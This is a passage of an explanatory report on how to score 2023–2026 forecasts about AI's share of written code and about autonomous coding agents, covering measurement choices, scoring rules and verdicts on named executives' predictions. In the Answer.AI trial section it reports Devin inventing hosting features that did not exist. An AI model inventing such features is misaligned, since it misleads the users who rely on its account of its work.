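# Scoring near-term predictions about AI-written code and research assistance, 2023–2026

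## How a prediction about AI-written code is scored

Programmers have used AI models to write code since the early 2020s. The first popular tools were autocomplete systems, which suggested the next few words or lines as a person typed. Chatbots came next, followed by coding agents, which carry out a software task over many steps by writing, running and testing code themselves.

Between 2023 and 2026, executives and researchers at AI companies predicted when AI would write most code, when software agents would work on their own, and when AI would serve as a research assistant. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Most of the predicted dates have now passed. The predictions are hard to check, partly because a single company's share of AI-written code can be 50%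 or 84% depending on how it is counted, and partly because few of the forecasters said what would prove them wrong.

### What a checkable forecast contains

A forecast that two strangers could check and agree about has six parts: an event, a population, a measure, a due date, a probability and a judge. The table compares a bare remark with a version that has all six. Merged code means code that has entered a shared codebase, not scripts that someone runs once and discards.

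| Part | "AI will write 90% of the code" | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI "writes" code, which may or may not include autocomplete | An AI model produces the text of a line, whoever asked for it |
| Population | "The code" | Code merged into Company X's main codebase |
| Measure | None | Share of added lines |
| Due date | None | The month of June 2027 |
| Probability | None | 70% |
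| Judge | None | An outside auditor with access to the company's records |

A forecast consists of a probability and resolution criteria, the rule for deciding whether the forecast came true. Ideally, the forecaster sets that rule in advance.

A prediction about AI-written code is hardest to score when it doesn't say whose code it covers. "The code" can mean one company's code (the company reading) or all the code that professional programmers write (the industry reading). An AI company whose staff use their own product all day will probably pass a given threshold well before a bank does. In October 2025, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treated the company reading of Amodei's remark as the charitable one. It described the industry reading as also reasonable but substantially worse for him.

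The verdict can depend on the judge, because careful people choose different measures. Taylor, who grades other people's forecasts each year, marked Amodei's remark "False in the relevant sense" in *2025 in AI predictions* and dismissed the number of lines as an irrelevant metric. Redwood Research graded the remark mainly by merged lines. Both concluded that Amodei was wrong, but if merged lines had been at 92%, they might well have disagreed, and his remark would not have settled who was right. A judge also has to decide what evidence to accept. Redwood Research put little trust in figures that executives give offhand in interviews, and much more in precise statements in system cards, the technical documents that companies publish with new models.

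When people bet money on a prediction, they supply the parts that are otherwise missing. Taylor's collection of predictions includes a bet by Michael Druggan, who will pay $1,000 if, on 31 December 2030, a named third person says that AI has not yet generated any interesting mathematics research, and will collect $1,000 if that person says it has. "Interesting" is too vague to serve as a measure, but the bet names someone to judge it. Because the stakes are even, the bet makes sense for Druggan only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 50%.

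### Code share and its denominators

Code share is the fraction of some stated body of new code that AI wrote. With A for the AI-written lines and H for the human-written lines,

s = A / (A + H).

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, defines the "AI contribution rate" in just this way in *AI activity and impact*, the documentation for its dashboard. It counts lines that programmers have committed, meaning saved to the project's history. The arithmetic is simple, but it is difficult to decide what to count in A, in H, or in neither.

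Early figures mostly came from autocomplete. In *AI in software engineering at Google*, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) reported that AI assistance completed 50% of code characters. They divided the characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones engineers typed by hand, leaving out copied and pasted text. Their 37% acceptance rate is how often engineers accepted a suggestion that had stayed on screen for more than three-quarters of a second. GitHub's *The economic impact of the AI-powered developer lifecycle* (2023) gave 46% for Copilot, the company's autocomplete tool, counting only code in files where Copilot was switched on.

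Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written*, which explains the metric used in the code editor Windsurf, shows most clearly how much a score depends on what is counted. The formula is 100 × W / (W + D), where W is the bytes of new code that came from Windsurf and D is the bytes the developer typed, both measured when the code is committed. Until June 2025 the company could not track edits by its coding agent, so it left them out of both W and D. On 12 June it began adding them to W, and customers' percentages rose dramatically overnight, though nobody had changed how they worked. Within the company, the figure was 41% on plugins without an agent and 95% on the editor with one. Cognition also lists what inflates the number. Documentation counts as code, and a few employees building toy projects can skew the total for a whole organisation. Routine boilerplate, which is the part AI is most likely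 to write, can outweigh the core logic by a factor of ten or a hundred.

The usual denominator for a company's total output is merged lines of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80%, while the company's leaders had spoken of 90% or more. According to a footnote, the leaders' estimate was higher because it included scripts and experimental code. The tracking also has gaps, according to the same footnote, and the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated files that no human typed. H in that calculation therefore covers all lines not traced to Claude, which is a larger category than lines written by hand.

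A looser method counts any code that AI helped with. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* puts the share of code written "with Claude Code assistance" at 70–90% across the company's teams (Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent). This method could count a change in full even if an engineer wrote most of it and Claude tidied it up.

The broadest denominator is all code that was useful to anyone, including scripts that ran once. Redwood Research estimated in October 2025 that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged lines at Anthropic, and that its share on this broader count was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. The broad count is hard to measure, and it needs rules for what to include. Redwood Research would exclude synthetic data and code that models generate during their own training. It would include code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such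 as a web page for viewing experiment results, if employees sometimes make that kind of thing.

These choices can determine whether a forecast of 80% is true or false. Suppose a company's staff merge 100,000 lines of code in one month, of which AI wrote 50,000. They also produce 300,000 lines of throwaway scripts, of which AI wrote 95%, or 285,000. AI's share is 50% of merged lines, but 84% of all useful code if the scripts are included (335,000 of 400,000 lines). If the merged lines arrived in 1,000 commits and AI contributed to 800 of them, the share of commits with any AI help is 80%. An executive at this company could in good faith say "half" or "more than four-fifths".

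### What a high share implies about the work

A share of 90% sounds as if people had handed over nine-tenths of their work. It need not mean that. Suppose that programmers used to write H lines a month, all by hand, and that they still do. AI now adds enough code on top to make the total N times what it was. The total is NH, the AI-written part is NH − H, and so

s = (NH − H) / NH = 1 − 1/N.

If people write as much code by hand as before and AI-written code doubles the total, the AI-written share is 50%. If AI-written code raises the total tenfold, the share is 90%. The share would also be 90% if total output stayed flat and people wrote 90% less code by hand. Distinguishing these two cases requires knowing how much total output grew. If total output is N times its old level and the AI-written share is s, hand-written output is N × (1 − s) times its old level.

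Anthropic reports that "more than 80%" of its code is credited to Claude. According to *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If hand-written output had not changed, that increase would imply a share of 87.5%, close to the reported figure. If the share were exactly 80%, the code not credited to Claude would be 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the old volume. The two figures therefore do not by themselves establish that engineers type less than they did. Other evidence suggests that they do. Anthropic describes engineers as directing and reviewing rather than typing, and quotes an employee who had written no code personally for about five months.

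Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines measure quantity and not quality. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (Third Bit, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who replaces 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones, which improves the software but registers as a loss by line count. Commit counts and acceptance rates are no better as measures. Programmers who know that managers count commits make more and smaller ones, and a high acceptance rate shows only that suggestions looked plausible enough to accept.

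Kwa (2026), of METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, tried to convert the eightfold figure into uplift, or how much faster people work with AI than without it. The simplest version calculates research output by multiplying coding by all other work, each raised to the power of its share of working time. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps only with coding, then eight times the code yields 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research output.

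Kwa lists reasons why even that could be too high. AI code may be wordier. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who were allowed AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task, and dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 to correct for this would reduce it to 4.4. Some of the code may be barely useful, like a diagram of a project's task dependencies that nobody would have drawn by hand. The average is per active contributor, so a change in who commits code would also affect it, though Kwa doubts that this explains much. The resulting central estimate for Anthropic's researchers is about 2.5, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling.

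Other estimates are lower still. Redwood Research guessed that if AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, productivity would less than double. Cognition has generally heard from customers that the overall speedup is about half the percentage of code AI writes, so 90% corresponds to shipping software roughly 45% faster. These rough estimates measure different things, but none is close to tenfold. Because a forecast about code share can come true while productivity rises only modestly, it is fair to score the forecast in the unit the forecaster used.

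### Scores for probabilities and for delays

When a forecaster gives a probability, two standard formulas can turn it into a score. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse, since a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an average of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

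The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, measured in bits, and again lower is better. The 70% forecaster scores 0.51 bits if the event happens and 1.74 bits if it doesn't, because the forecast gave that outcome only 30%. A rival who said 20% gave 80% to the event not happening and scores 0.32 bits in that case, a lead of 1.42 bits. Each bit of lead represents a factor of two in the probability given to the actual outcome. Redwood Research put its author's lead over Amodei at a little over one bit.

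The two formulas behave very differently at the extremes. A failed forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 at 90% confidence and only slightly more, 0.98, at 99%. The score in bits doubles over the same range, from 3.3 to 6.6, and is infinite at 100%. Neither score is very informative for a single event. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. For example, about 70% of the events to which someone gives a 70% chance should happen.

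For dates, a simpler measure is the stretch factor, which is the time an event took divided by the time the forecast allowed. A value of 1 means the event happened on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as forecast. If the event has not happened yet, the time elapsed so far gives a minimum. When a forecast gives a range, the scorer has to choose which point in it to measure against. Redwood Research expected Amodei's three to six months to become 9 to 15, which is a stretch of 1.5 to 2.5 against the end of his range and 2 to 3.3 against its midpoint. Using the end of the range is more lenient and easier to defend. Readers also need to know the delay itself, because being six months late gives a stretch factor of 2 on a six-month forecast but only 1.1 on a five-year one.

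Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* points out that when someone gives an event a 50% chance of happening by a certain date, it should happen after that date about half the time. One missed date is therefore weak evidence of over-optimism, but a long run of them from the same people is strong evidence.

### Hedges, missing probabilities and verdicts

Most public forecasts don't state a probability. Only one of the twelve predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded included one. A scorer can assume a probability, as Redwood Research did when it read "three to six months" as a median of four and a half months, and hence a chance of around 65% by month six. Another scorer could reasonably read the same words as near-certainty and assume 90%. If the event doesn't happen by then, the penalty is 1.5 bits under the first assumption and 3.3 under the second, so much of the score depends on the scorer's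 guess. When a forecast has no stated probability, it is safer to rely on a verdict and a stretch factor, and to print the assumed probability beside any score in bits.

A speaker who says "I think we'll be there", "I expect" or "probably" commits to better than even odds, but one who says "may", "could" or "plausible" commits to very little, because a person who privately thinks 15% and one who thinks 60% can both use those words honestly. Listeners tend to drop the hedge. The second half of Amodei's remark was about what "may" be the case after twelve months, and Redwood Research notes that people often misread it as something he expected. One can still check whether the event happened by the date, but a speaker who said "may" should get no credit if it did and no blame if it didn't.

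Five verdicts cover the cases, with early December 2026 as the cut-off:

- Met on time: the event happened by the due date, or by the end of the range if the forecaster gave one.
- Met late: it happened after the due date but before the cut-off.
- Missed: the due date has passed and the event has still not happened. A miss can turn into "met late" in time.
- Cannot be resolved: the wording is too loose, or the public evidence too thin, for two fair-minded judges to agree.
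- Not yet due: the date is still ahead.

A forecast with two sensible readings gets a verdict for each. The same forecast can easily be met late if it refers to code at one company and missed if it refers to code across the industry. Averaging the two verdicts would hide this difference, which is more useful than the average.

### Which predictions get into collections

Counting the misses among quoted predictions is an unreliable way to tell whether people in AI are too optimistic, because some predictions are more likely to be quoted than others. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, gives five reasons why early dates for human-level AI reach the public record more often than late ones. Three of them are that people speak up when their view is surprising, that they talk more about what seems close and alarming, and that compilers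 record "AI will arrive by then" as a prediction but overlook "it will not". For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor took opposite sides of a bet about 2029, but one dataset listed a prediction for Kurzweil and none for Kapor.

Some predictions are lost before anyone tries to compile them because they are never written down. If ten authors write books about the year 2050 and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The fifth reason is selection in who becomes an expert. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who enter a field tend to be those who were already hopeful about it. This bears directly on insiders, who work at companies building leading AI models and can see unreleased systems and internal data.

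AI Impacts' estimates, such as a gap of less than a decade between public statements and surveys, concern forecasts of human-level AI, so their sizes do not carry over to a claim about the next six months. The same mechanism still applies, because a journalist would not print an executive's prediction that AI's share of the code will rise from 30% to 35%.

Taylor describes the predictions gathered each year as a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Of the twelve predictions graded for 2025, one was correct and one was partially correct. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, who had predicted what AI would fail to do. That is a poor record for the people on the list, but it cannot supply an error rate for insiders in general, because the predictions of those who expected slower progress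 mostly went unrecorded. Surveys are less prone to this bias because every respondent gets the same question and the unremarkable answers are recorded too.

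## Early code-share figures and forecasts, 2023 and 2024

The first widely quoted code share came from GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share their projects. On 14 February 2023, GitHub (2023) reported that its autocomplete tool, Copilot, was writing an average of 46% of its users' code, up from 27% in June 2022. Among users working in Java, the share was 61%. The 46% covers only files with Copilot switched on, so it leaves out programmers who didn't use the tool.

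In a companion post, GitHub described the 2022 figure as a share of "developers' code files on average", and an average of percentages can be far from AI's share of all the code combined. For example, if one developer produces 900 lines, 20% of them from AI, and another produces 100 lines, 80% of them from AI, the average of the two percentages is 50%, but AI wrote only 260 of the 1,000 lines, or 26%. GitHub gave no formula with its announcement, so outsiders can't convert the 46% into a share of all the code combined.

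### What an autocomplete tool counts

Copilot ran inside the code editor. At suitable moments, such as when the cursor was not in the middle of a word, it sent some of the developer's code to a language model and displayed the model's continuation. The developer could accept the suggestion with a keystroke or ignore it. When the developer accepted a suggestion, Copilot recorded its length in characters, then checked at intervals of up to ten minutes whether the text was still there.

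In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub published figures for each step. They had four weeks of logs from early 2022 for 2,047 users of the free preview.

| Step | Average per user over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Moments when a suggestion might have been useful | 13,085 |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 |
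| Accepted and unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 |
| Accepted and unchanged after ten minutes | 241 |
| Accepted and at most lightly edited after ten minutes | 382 |

Users accepted about 27% of the suggestions they saw. Fewer than half of the accepted suggestions were unchanged after ten minutes, though about three-quarters remained with no more than light editing. A company that counts all accepted suggestions as AI-written code will therefore report a higher share than one that counts only what developers keep.

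The acceptance rate and the code share are easy to confuse, especially as they were almost equal when Copilot went on general release in June 2022. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* gave an acceptance rate of 26%, alongside GitHub's code share of 27%. The match is a coincidence, because rejected suggestions lower the acceptance rate but don't affect code share. A tool that made many more suggestions, most of them bad, could raise its code share while its acceptance rate fell.

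Neither number is a strong indicator of whether the tool helped. Ziegler and colleagues compared the logs with a survey in which users rated their own productivity. Acceptance rate was the best predictor of those ratings, but its correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between users. The total number of accepted characters, the measure closest to the numerator of a code share, had a correlation of only 0.11, which accounts for about 1%.

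### Google's "more than a quarter"

Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022) put the AI share of new code at Google at 3%, measured in characters. The share had reached 50% by June 2024, according to Chandra and Tabachnyk. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2024), told investors that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code at Google", which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the AI share roughly halved in four months, even as Google's tools improved.

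The most likely explanation is that the October figure had a larger denominator, since the June count left out pasted text. A 50% share on the June count means that engineers accepted as many characters from AI as they typed. If the accepted characters made up only a quarter of all new code, typed characters made up another quarter, and the remaining half came from other sources, such as pasted text and files generated by other programs. That remainder could be smaller if engineers deleted a larger share of the accepted text than of their own typing before submitting the code. This is an inference from the definitions, since Pichai didn't explain the difference in October.

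Google executives later gave some detail on how the figure was measured. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI models were generating 25% of "the characters that we're checking into our code base" (Google's term for merging), with human oversight. In April, on Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai restated the figure as the share of checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", and said it was well over 30%.

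If 25 characters of a 100-character change came from AI, Dean's description would add 25 to the AI total, while a literal reading of Pichai's second version might count all 100, because the change involved an accepted suggestion. Dean's version is more credible, because Google's engineers had counted characters in both 2022 and 2024. But Dean was recalling Pichai's figure from memory, and neither gave a formula. The October 2024 number is probably best described as "characters of merged code that came from accepted AI suggestions". Google has since reported 50% and then 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

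### Forecasts that came with a date

Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's chief executive, forecast a much higher share before the 46% figure came out. DP Tribune's *Microsoft's Copilot AI is making rapid progress* (14 October 2022) reported his prediction that AI would handle "as much as 80%" of coding within five years, which means by October 2027. "As much as" is hard to score because, strictly speaking, 30% would satisfy it. The Decoder's *New AI model boosts GitHub Copilot's code generation capabilities* reported the same forecast as a plain expectation of 80%, which is the more useful reading.

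This forecast was not aggressive by the standards of the time. Dohmke put the share in Copilot's trial version at 40%, so reaching 80% in five years required an average rise of 8 percentage points a year. GitHub's published figure had risen by 19 points in the eight months to February 2023.

Dohmke's forecast has ten months left, and whether it comes true depends on whose code he meant. If one company is enough, the forecast has already come true at Anthropic, where AI writes more than 80% of merged code. Copilot's users are the more natural population, since Dohmke was talking about Copilot, but there may be no later figure comparable to the 46%. GitHub's current code-generation dashboard for customers counts the lines Copilot added or deleted and does not compare them with lines typed by hand.

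Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, the company best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, made a much stronger forecast. The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left* gives his wording as "There will be no programmers in five years." Agarwal (2023), in *AI will replace programmers in 5 years*, reported a similar remark on 1 April 2023, so the forecast falls due around April 2028.

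In Goldman Sachs' *Stability AI CEO says AI will prove more disruptive than the pandemic* (2023), Mostaque said that AI generated 41% of all new code on GitHub, which was almost certainly wrong. The number is close to the figures for Copilot's users. If Copilot wrote 46% of its users' code and other AI tools added little, Copilot users would have had to produce 89% of GitHub's new code to bring the total to 41% (0.41 / 0.46). Copilot had reached just over a million people, a small minority of GitHub's users. Mostaque had probably applied a figure for Copilot users to everyone on GitHub.

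As worded, the forecast will almost certainly be wrong. In an April 2026 reply to a critic, reproduced in Willison (2026), Google said that more than 40,000 of its software engineers were using coding agents every week. For the forecast to come true, all of them and every programmer elsewhere would have to stop being programmers within about 16 months. The forecast would be more accurate if "programmer" meant someone who types code by hand, since some engineers at AI companies already type almost none. But Agarwal reported it as a prediction that AI would replace programmers, which is a claim about jobs.

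The clearest opposing forecast came from François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google who doubted that language models were close to general intelligence. According to Easy Cloud's AI Newsletter, he expected the number of professional software engineers to rise from 26 million to between 30 and 35 million in five years. The forecast seems to date from early 2024, so it would come due in early 2029.

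Chollet's forecast is better specified than Mostaque's, with a population, a measure and a range, though it has no probability and nobody named to judge it. The range implies growth of between 2.9% and 6.1% a year. Evidence so far is thin. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said about 30 million people know how to program, in a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2025). That figure includes people who aren't paid to program, so it can't be compared with Chollet's 26 million. In *The Next Two Years of Software Engineering*, Osmani cites a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that software jobs in the United States will grow by about 15% between 2024 and 2034. That is 1.4% a year, less than half the lowest rate in Chollet's range. The projection covers one country and is itself a forecast, but it suggests that Chollet could be too optimistic about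 programmers' jobs even if Mostaque is far too pessimistic. Both would be wrong if, for example, 20 million engineers remained.

### Forecasts that came without one

Dohmke repeated the 80% forecast in 2023 but dropped the date. The Lifeboat Foundation's *GitHub CEO says Copilot will write 80% of code "sooner than later"* (2023), an excerpt from an interview with the magazine Freethink, quotes him as saying, "Sooner than later, 80% of the code is going to be written by Copilot." Without a deadline, the forecast can never be scored as wrong. It also names a single product, so read literally, code from rival tools would not count toward the 80%. Dohmke added that this didn't mean developers would be replaced, a point on which he agreed with Chollet. The number of programmers can grow even if AI writes a high share of code, provided that people want enough additional software.

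Huang's remark is harder still to score because it was mainly advice. According to theodp, in *Nvidia CEO Says Kids Shouldn't Learn To Code*, someone asked him at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2024 what people should learn and how they should educate their children. He recalled that for 10 or 15 years speakers on such stages had called it vital for children to learn computer science, and argued that the opposite was now closer to the truth. Nvidia's own account quotes him as saying that the company's job is to create technology "that nobody has to program" and that "everybody in the world is now a programmer". A month later, TechSpot reported, he said more mildly that programming would not be essential for success.

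Only the milder version resembles a prediction, and it was arguably true before AI could write any code, since most successful people have never programmed. Huang said everybody was a programmer, but a year later he estimated that there were 30 million programmers, about 0.4% of the world's population. He used the word first for people who can tell a computer what to do in ordinary language and later for people who know a programming language. Testing the advice would mean comparing children who learned to code with similar children who didn't, and a child who was ten in 2024 won't be looking for a first job until the 2030s.

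| Forecast | Made | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmke: AI does up to 80% of coding | October 2022 | October 2027 | Not yet due |
| Mostaque: no programmers | By April 2023 | About April 2028 | Not yet due; very unlikely as worded |
| Chollet: 30–35 million professional software engineers | Probably early 2024 | About early 2029 | Not yet due |
| Dohmke: Copilot writes 80% of the code | By July 2023 | None | Cannot be resolved |
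| Huang: children need not learn to code | February 2024 | None | Cannot be resolved |

None of these forecasts can be scored as right or wrong yet. Five-year forecasts were common in 2023 and 2024, although Matt Garman of Amazon Web Services made a forecast in 2024 that fell due in 2026.

### When a person accepts every suggestion

The early figures were good evidence that the tools were improving. Google's count went from 3% to 50% in under two years, and programmers would not have kept accepting text that was useless to them. But the figures did not measure work done without a person, because the counting method required one. Text from Copilot counted only after a developer had looked at it and accepted it. In the logs that Ziegler and colleagues studied, developers saw about 22 suggestions per hour of active use and accepted about six.

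Accepted suggestions also came to only about 335 characters an hour, which a moderately fast typist, at 200 characters a minute, could enter in under two minutes. If GitHub's 27% code share applied to the same users, they produced only about 1,240 characters of new code an hour in total. They evidently spent most of the hour on work other than entering code, and a code share doesn't measure that work.

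At Google, Chandra and Tabachnyk noticed that AI suggestions were turning code authors into reviewers, and that the time spent reviewing had to be weighed against the benefit. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, a newsletter for software engineers, called "reviewed and accepted by engineers" the most interesting part of Pichai's October statement. Google still had a person check AI-written code before release, even though its automated testing was among the heaviest in the industry.

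Counting accepted suggestions misses code written by coding agents, which edit files directly, often several in a row, without anyone accepting each edit. In a sample record from *Lines of Code metrics*, part of GitHub's current Copilot documentation, an agent adds 2,342 lines with zero acceptances. GitHub now records agents' edits separately for this reason, but that count doesn't show whether an agent worked alone for an hour or a programmer corrected it every few minutes.

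In 2024 Google's engineers regarded unattended work as mostly a future prospect. Chandra and Tabachnyk wrote that June that automating a whole task, from diagnosing a problem to merging the fix, had begun to show "initial evidence of feasibility". They pointed to prototypes from companies such as Cognition, which had announced its agent Devin in March. Dean, in the interview with Patel, imagined a system that might work on its own for ten minutes, perhaps interrupting the programmer after five to ask for input.

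## Dates given for autonomous software engineers, 2024 to 2026

Typing code is a small part of a software engineer's job. Engineers also interpret vague requests, navigate other people's code, plan and review changes, and fix what breaks. WWT's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, which carries Cognition's assessment of its own coding agent, puts coding at only 20% of engineering time. A forecast that AI will do the whole job is therefore stronger than a forecast of what share of code AI will write, and it needs different evidence.

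### Devin and its first users

Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, the company's chief executive, Wu (2024), called it a "tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. Devin worked in its own computing environment, with a command line, a code editor and a web browser. The title described an existing product, so it had no due date, but outsiders could check whether the description was accurate once they had access.

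Cognition's main evidence was a score on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from 2,294 problem reports in open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code as it stood at the time, and must write a fix. The fix counts only if it passes all the tests, including at least one that the original code failed. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen problems, or 13.86%, with a limit of 45 minutes on each. The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% when the testers told the model which files to edit.

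Devin's score was a large advance, and a sample of 570 problems is big enough to rule out luck (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 17%). The score may understate what Devin could do. In one problem it made the requested change in several files but missed two, which counted as a complete failure. Another problem required the exact wording of an error message that the report didn't give. When Cognition showed Devin the tests in advance, it solved 23 of 100 problems, which is still far below what an employer would expect of an engineer given the tests and well-described problems.

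Answer.AI, a small AI research company, then tried Devin on its own work for a month. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, reported 3 successes in 20 tasks.

| Type of task | Success | Inconclusive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Do research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change existing code | 0 | 0 | 5 |

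Devin copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets in about an hour, with a few minutes of human attention, and built a planet tracker from instructions that a team member sent by phone. Its third success was a set of research notes whose sample code contained errors. Devin failed all nine tasks on existing code, which is what most engineers work on. Three of the five attempts to change existing code involved nbdev, a tool that is central to Answer.AI's work but unusual elsewhere, so the trial may have been harder than one at an ordinary company. The trial was also small, and with 3 successes in 20 tasks, the underlying success rate could be from about 5% to 36%.

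The failures also took up people's time. One team member worked with Devin for several hours on a feature before giving up and writing it by hand in about 90 minutes. When the team asked for a deployment that their hosting service didn't support, Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features that did not exist. Husain and colleagues found no pattern that predicted which tasks Devin could do, so they could not give it only the easy ones.

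A user at another AI company, Liquid AI, had a similar experience. In *Testing Devin* (2024), Devin fully succeeded at one task in ten, the simplest, at a total cost of $212. The user kept the subscription and by April 2025 had a favourable view of Devin, though not as an autonomous engineer. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) likened it to having three to five interns per engineer, with a ceiling of about five because the engineer still had to finish their work.

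Devin has since improved a great deal. Between late August and mid-October 2026, developers merged about 70% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) it opened on public GitHub projects. Cognition has reported $492 million in annualised revenue, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026). The merge rate shows that Devin became useful after the label it was launched with had turned out to be wrong, but it doesn't measure how much of an engineer's job Devin can do, because people mostly assign it work they expect it to manage.

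### Agents in the workforce in 2025

In early 2025, executives at OpenAI and Meta made claims about AI engineers and workers, two of them with a date.

| Forecaster | Event | Hedge | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | First AI agents join the workforce and change companies' output | "We believe", "may" | End of 2025 | Missed for work in general; cannot be resolved for software |
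| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | AI that can act as a mid-level engineer | "Probably" | End of 2025 | Missed for the whole job; cannot be resolved for coding alone |
| Sarah Friar, OpenAI | An "agentic software engineer" | None | None | Cannot be resolved |

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that in 2025 the first agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Because he said "may", the verdict covers only whether it happened. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, argues in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that it did not. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had said that agents would do chores such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms that year. Newport describes ChatGPT Agent, a product meant for such chores, spending fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu.

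Newport makes an exception for programming, where agents had become impressive. The industry had reasonably hoped that the same skill would carry over to other work, but no equivalent for other jobs arrived. Newport also cites OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who complained of "overpredictions" in the industry and preferred to speak of a decade of agents.

Programmers who used the models released in November 2025 described a sudden change. *10 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"* (Willison, 2026) collects several of their accounts. Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic, gave the new models projects that would have taken months by hand, and the models kept completing them correctly. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, converted a difficult dataset over a weekend and estimated that the firm would once have charged $350,000 for the job. Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that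 coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

These accounts don't contradict Newport, who was writing mainly about jobs other than programming. They also don't show that Altman's date was right. If Karpathy is right, agents had only a few weeks of 2025 in which to change any company's output. The accounts are also enthusiasts' impressions, often of side projects with no customers or colleagues to satisfy. Agents may still have materially changed output at some software companies by December, but Altman gave no threshold for "materially", so fair-minded judges could easily disagree about whether he was right.

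On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta and other companies would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could effectively be "a sort of mid-level engineer" able to write code. Companies define that grade differently, but a mid-level engineer can usually finish a task lasting several days with little supervision. The best models were well short of that for most of 2025. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR found that GPT-5, released in August, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take 25 minutes. Late in the year, Cognition reviewed Devin and rated it senior at understanding a codebase but only junior at execution.

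Zuckerberg's forecast was therefore wrong if he meant that AI would do the engineer's job. The models of November 2025 might have qualified if he meant only that AI would write code as well as such an engineer, but he described no test for deciding whether they did.

Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the most detailed description of what an autonomous software engineer would do. In early 2025 she said that a coming product called A-SWE, for "agentic software engineer", would build an application from a request, then test, debug and document it. In May 2025 OpenAI released Codex, a coding agent that does all of these things to some degree. Whether Codex fulfils her prediction depends on how much of its work a person must check or redo. Friar set no standard for this and gave no date.

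### Eight-hour days by mid-2026

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made a forecast in September 2025 that was easier to check. Taylor recorded it as a prediction that models would "be able to autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" by mid-2026. Schrittwieser based it on METR's time horizons, which express a model's capability as a length of time.

To calculate a time horizon, METR first pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for any task length. One can write the curve as

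P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k is a number that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

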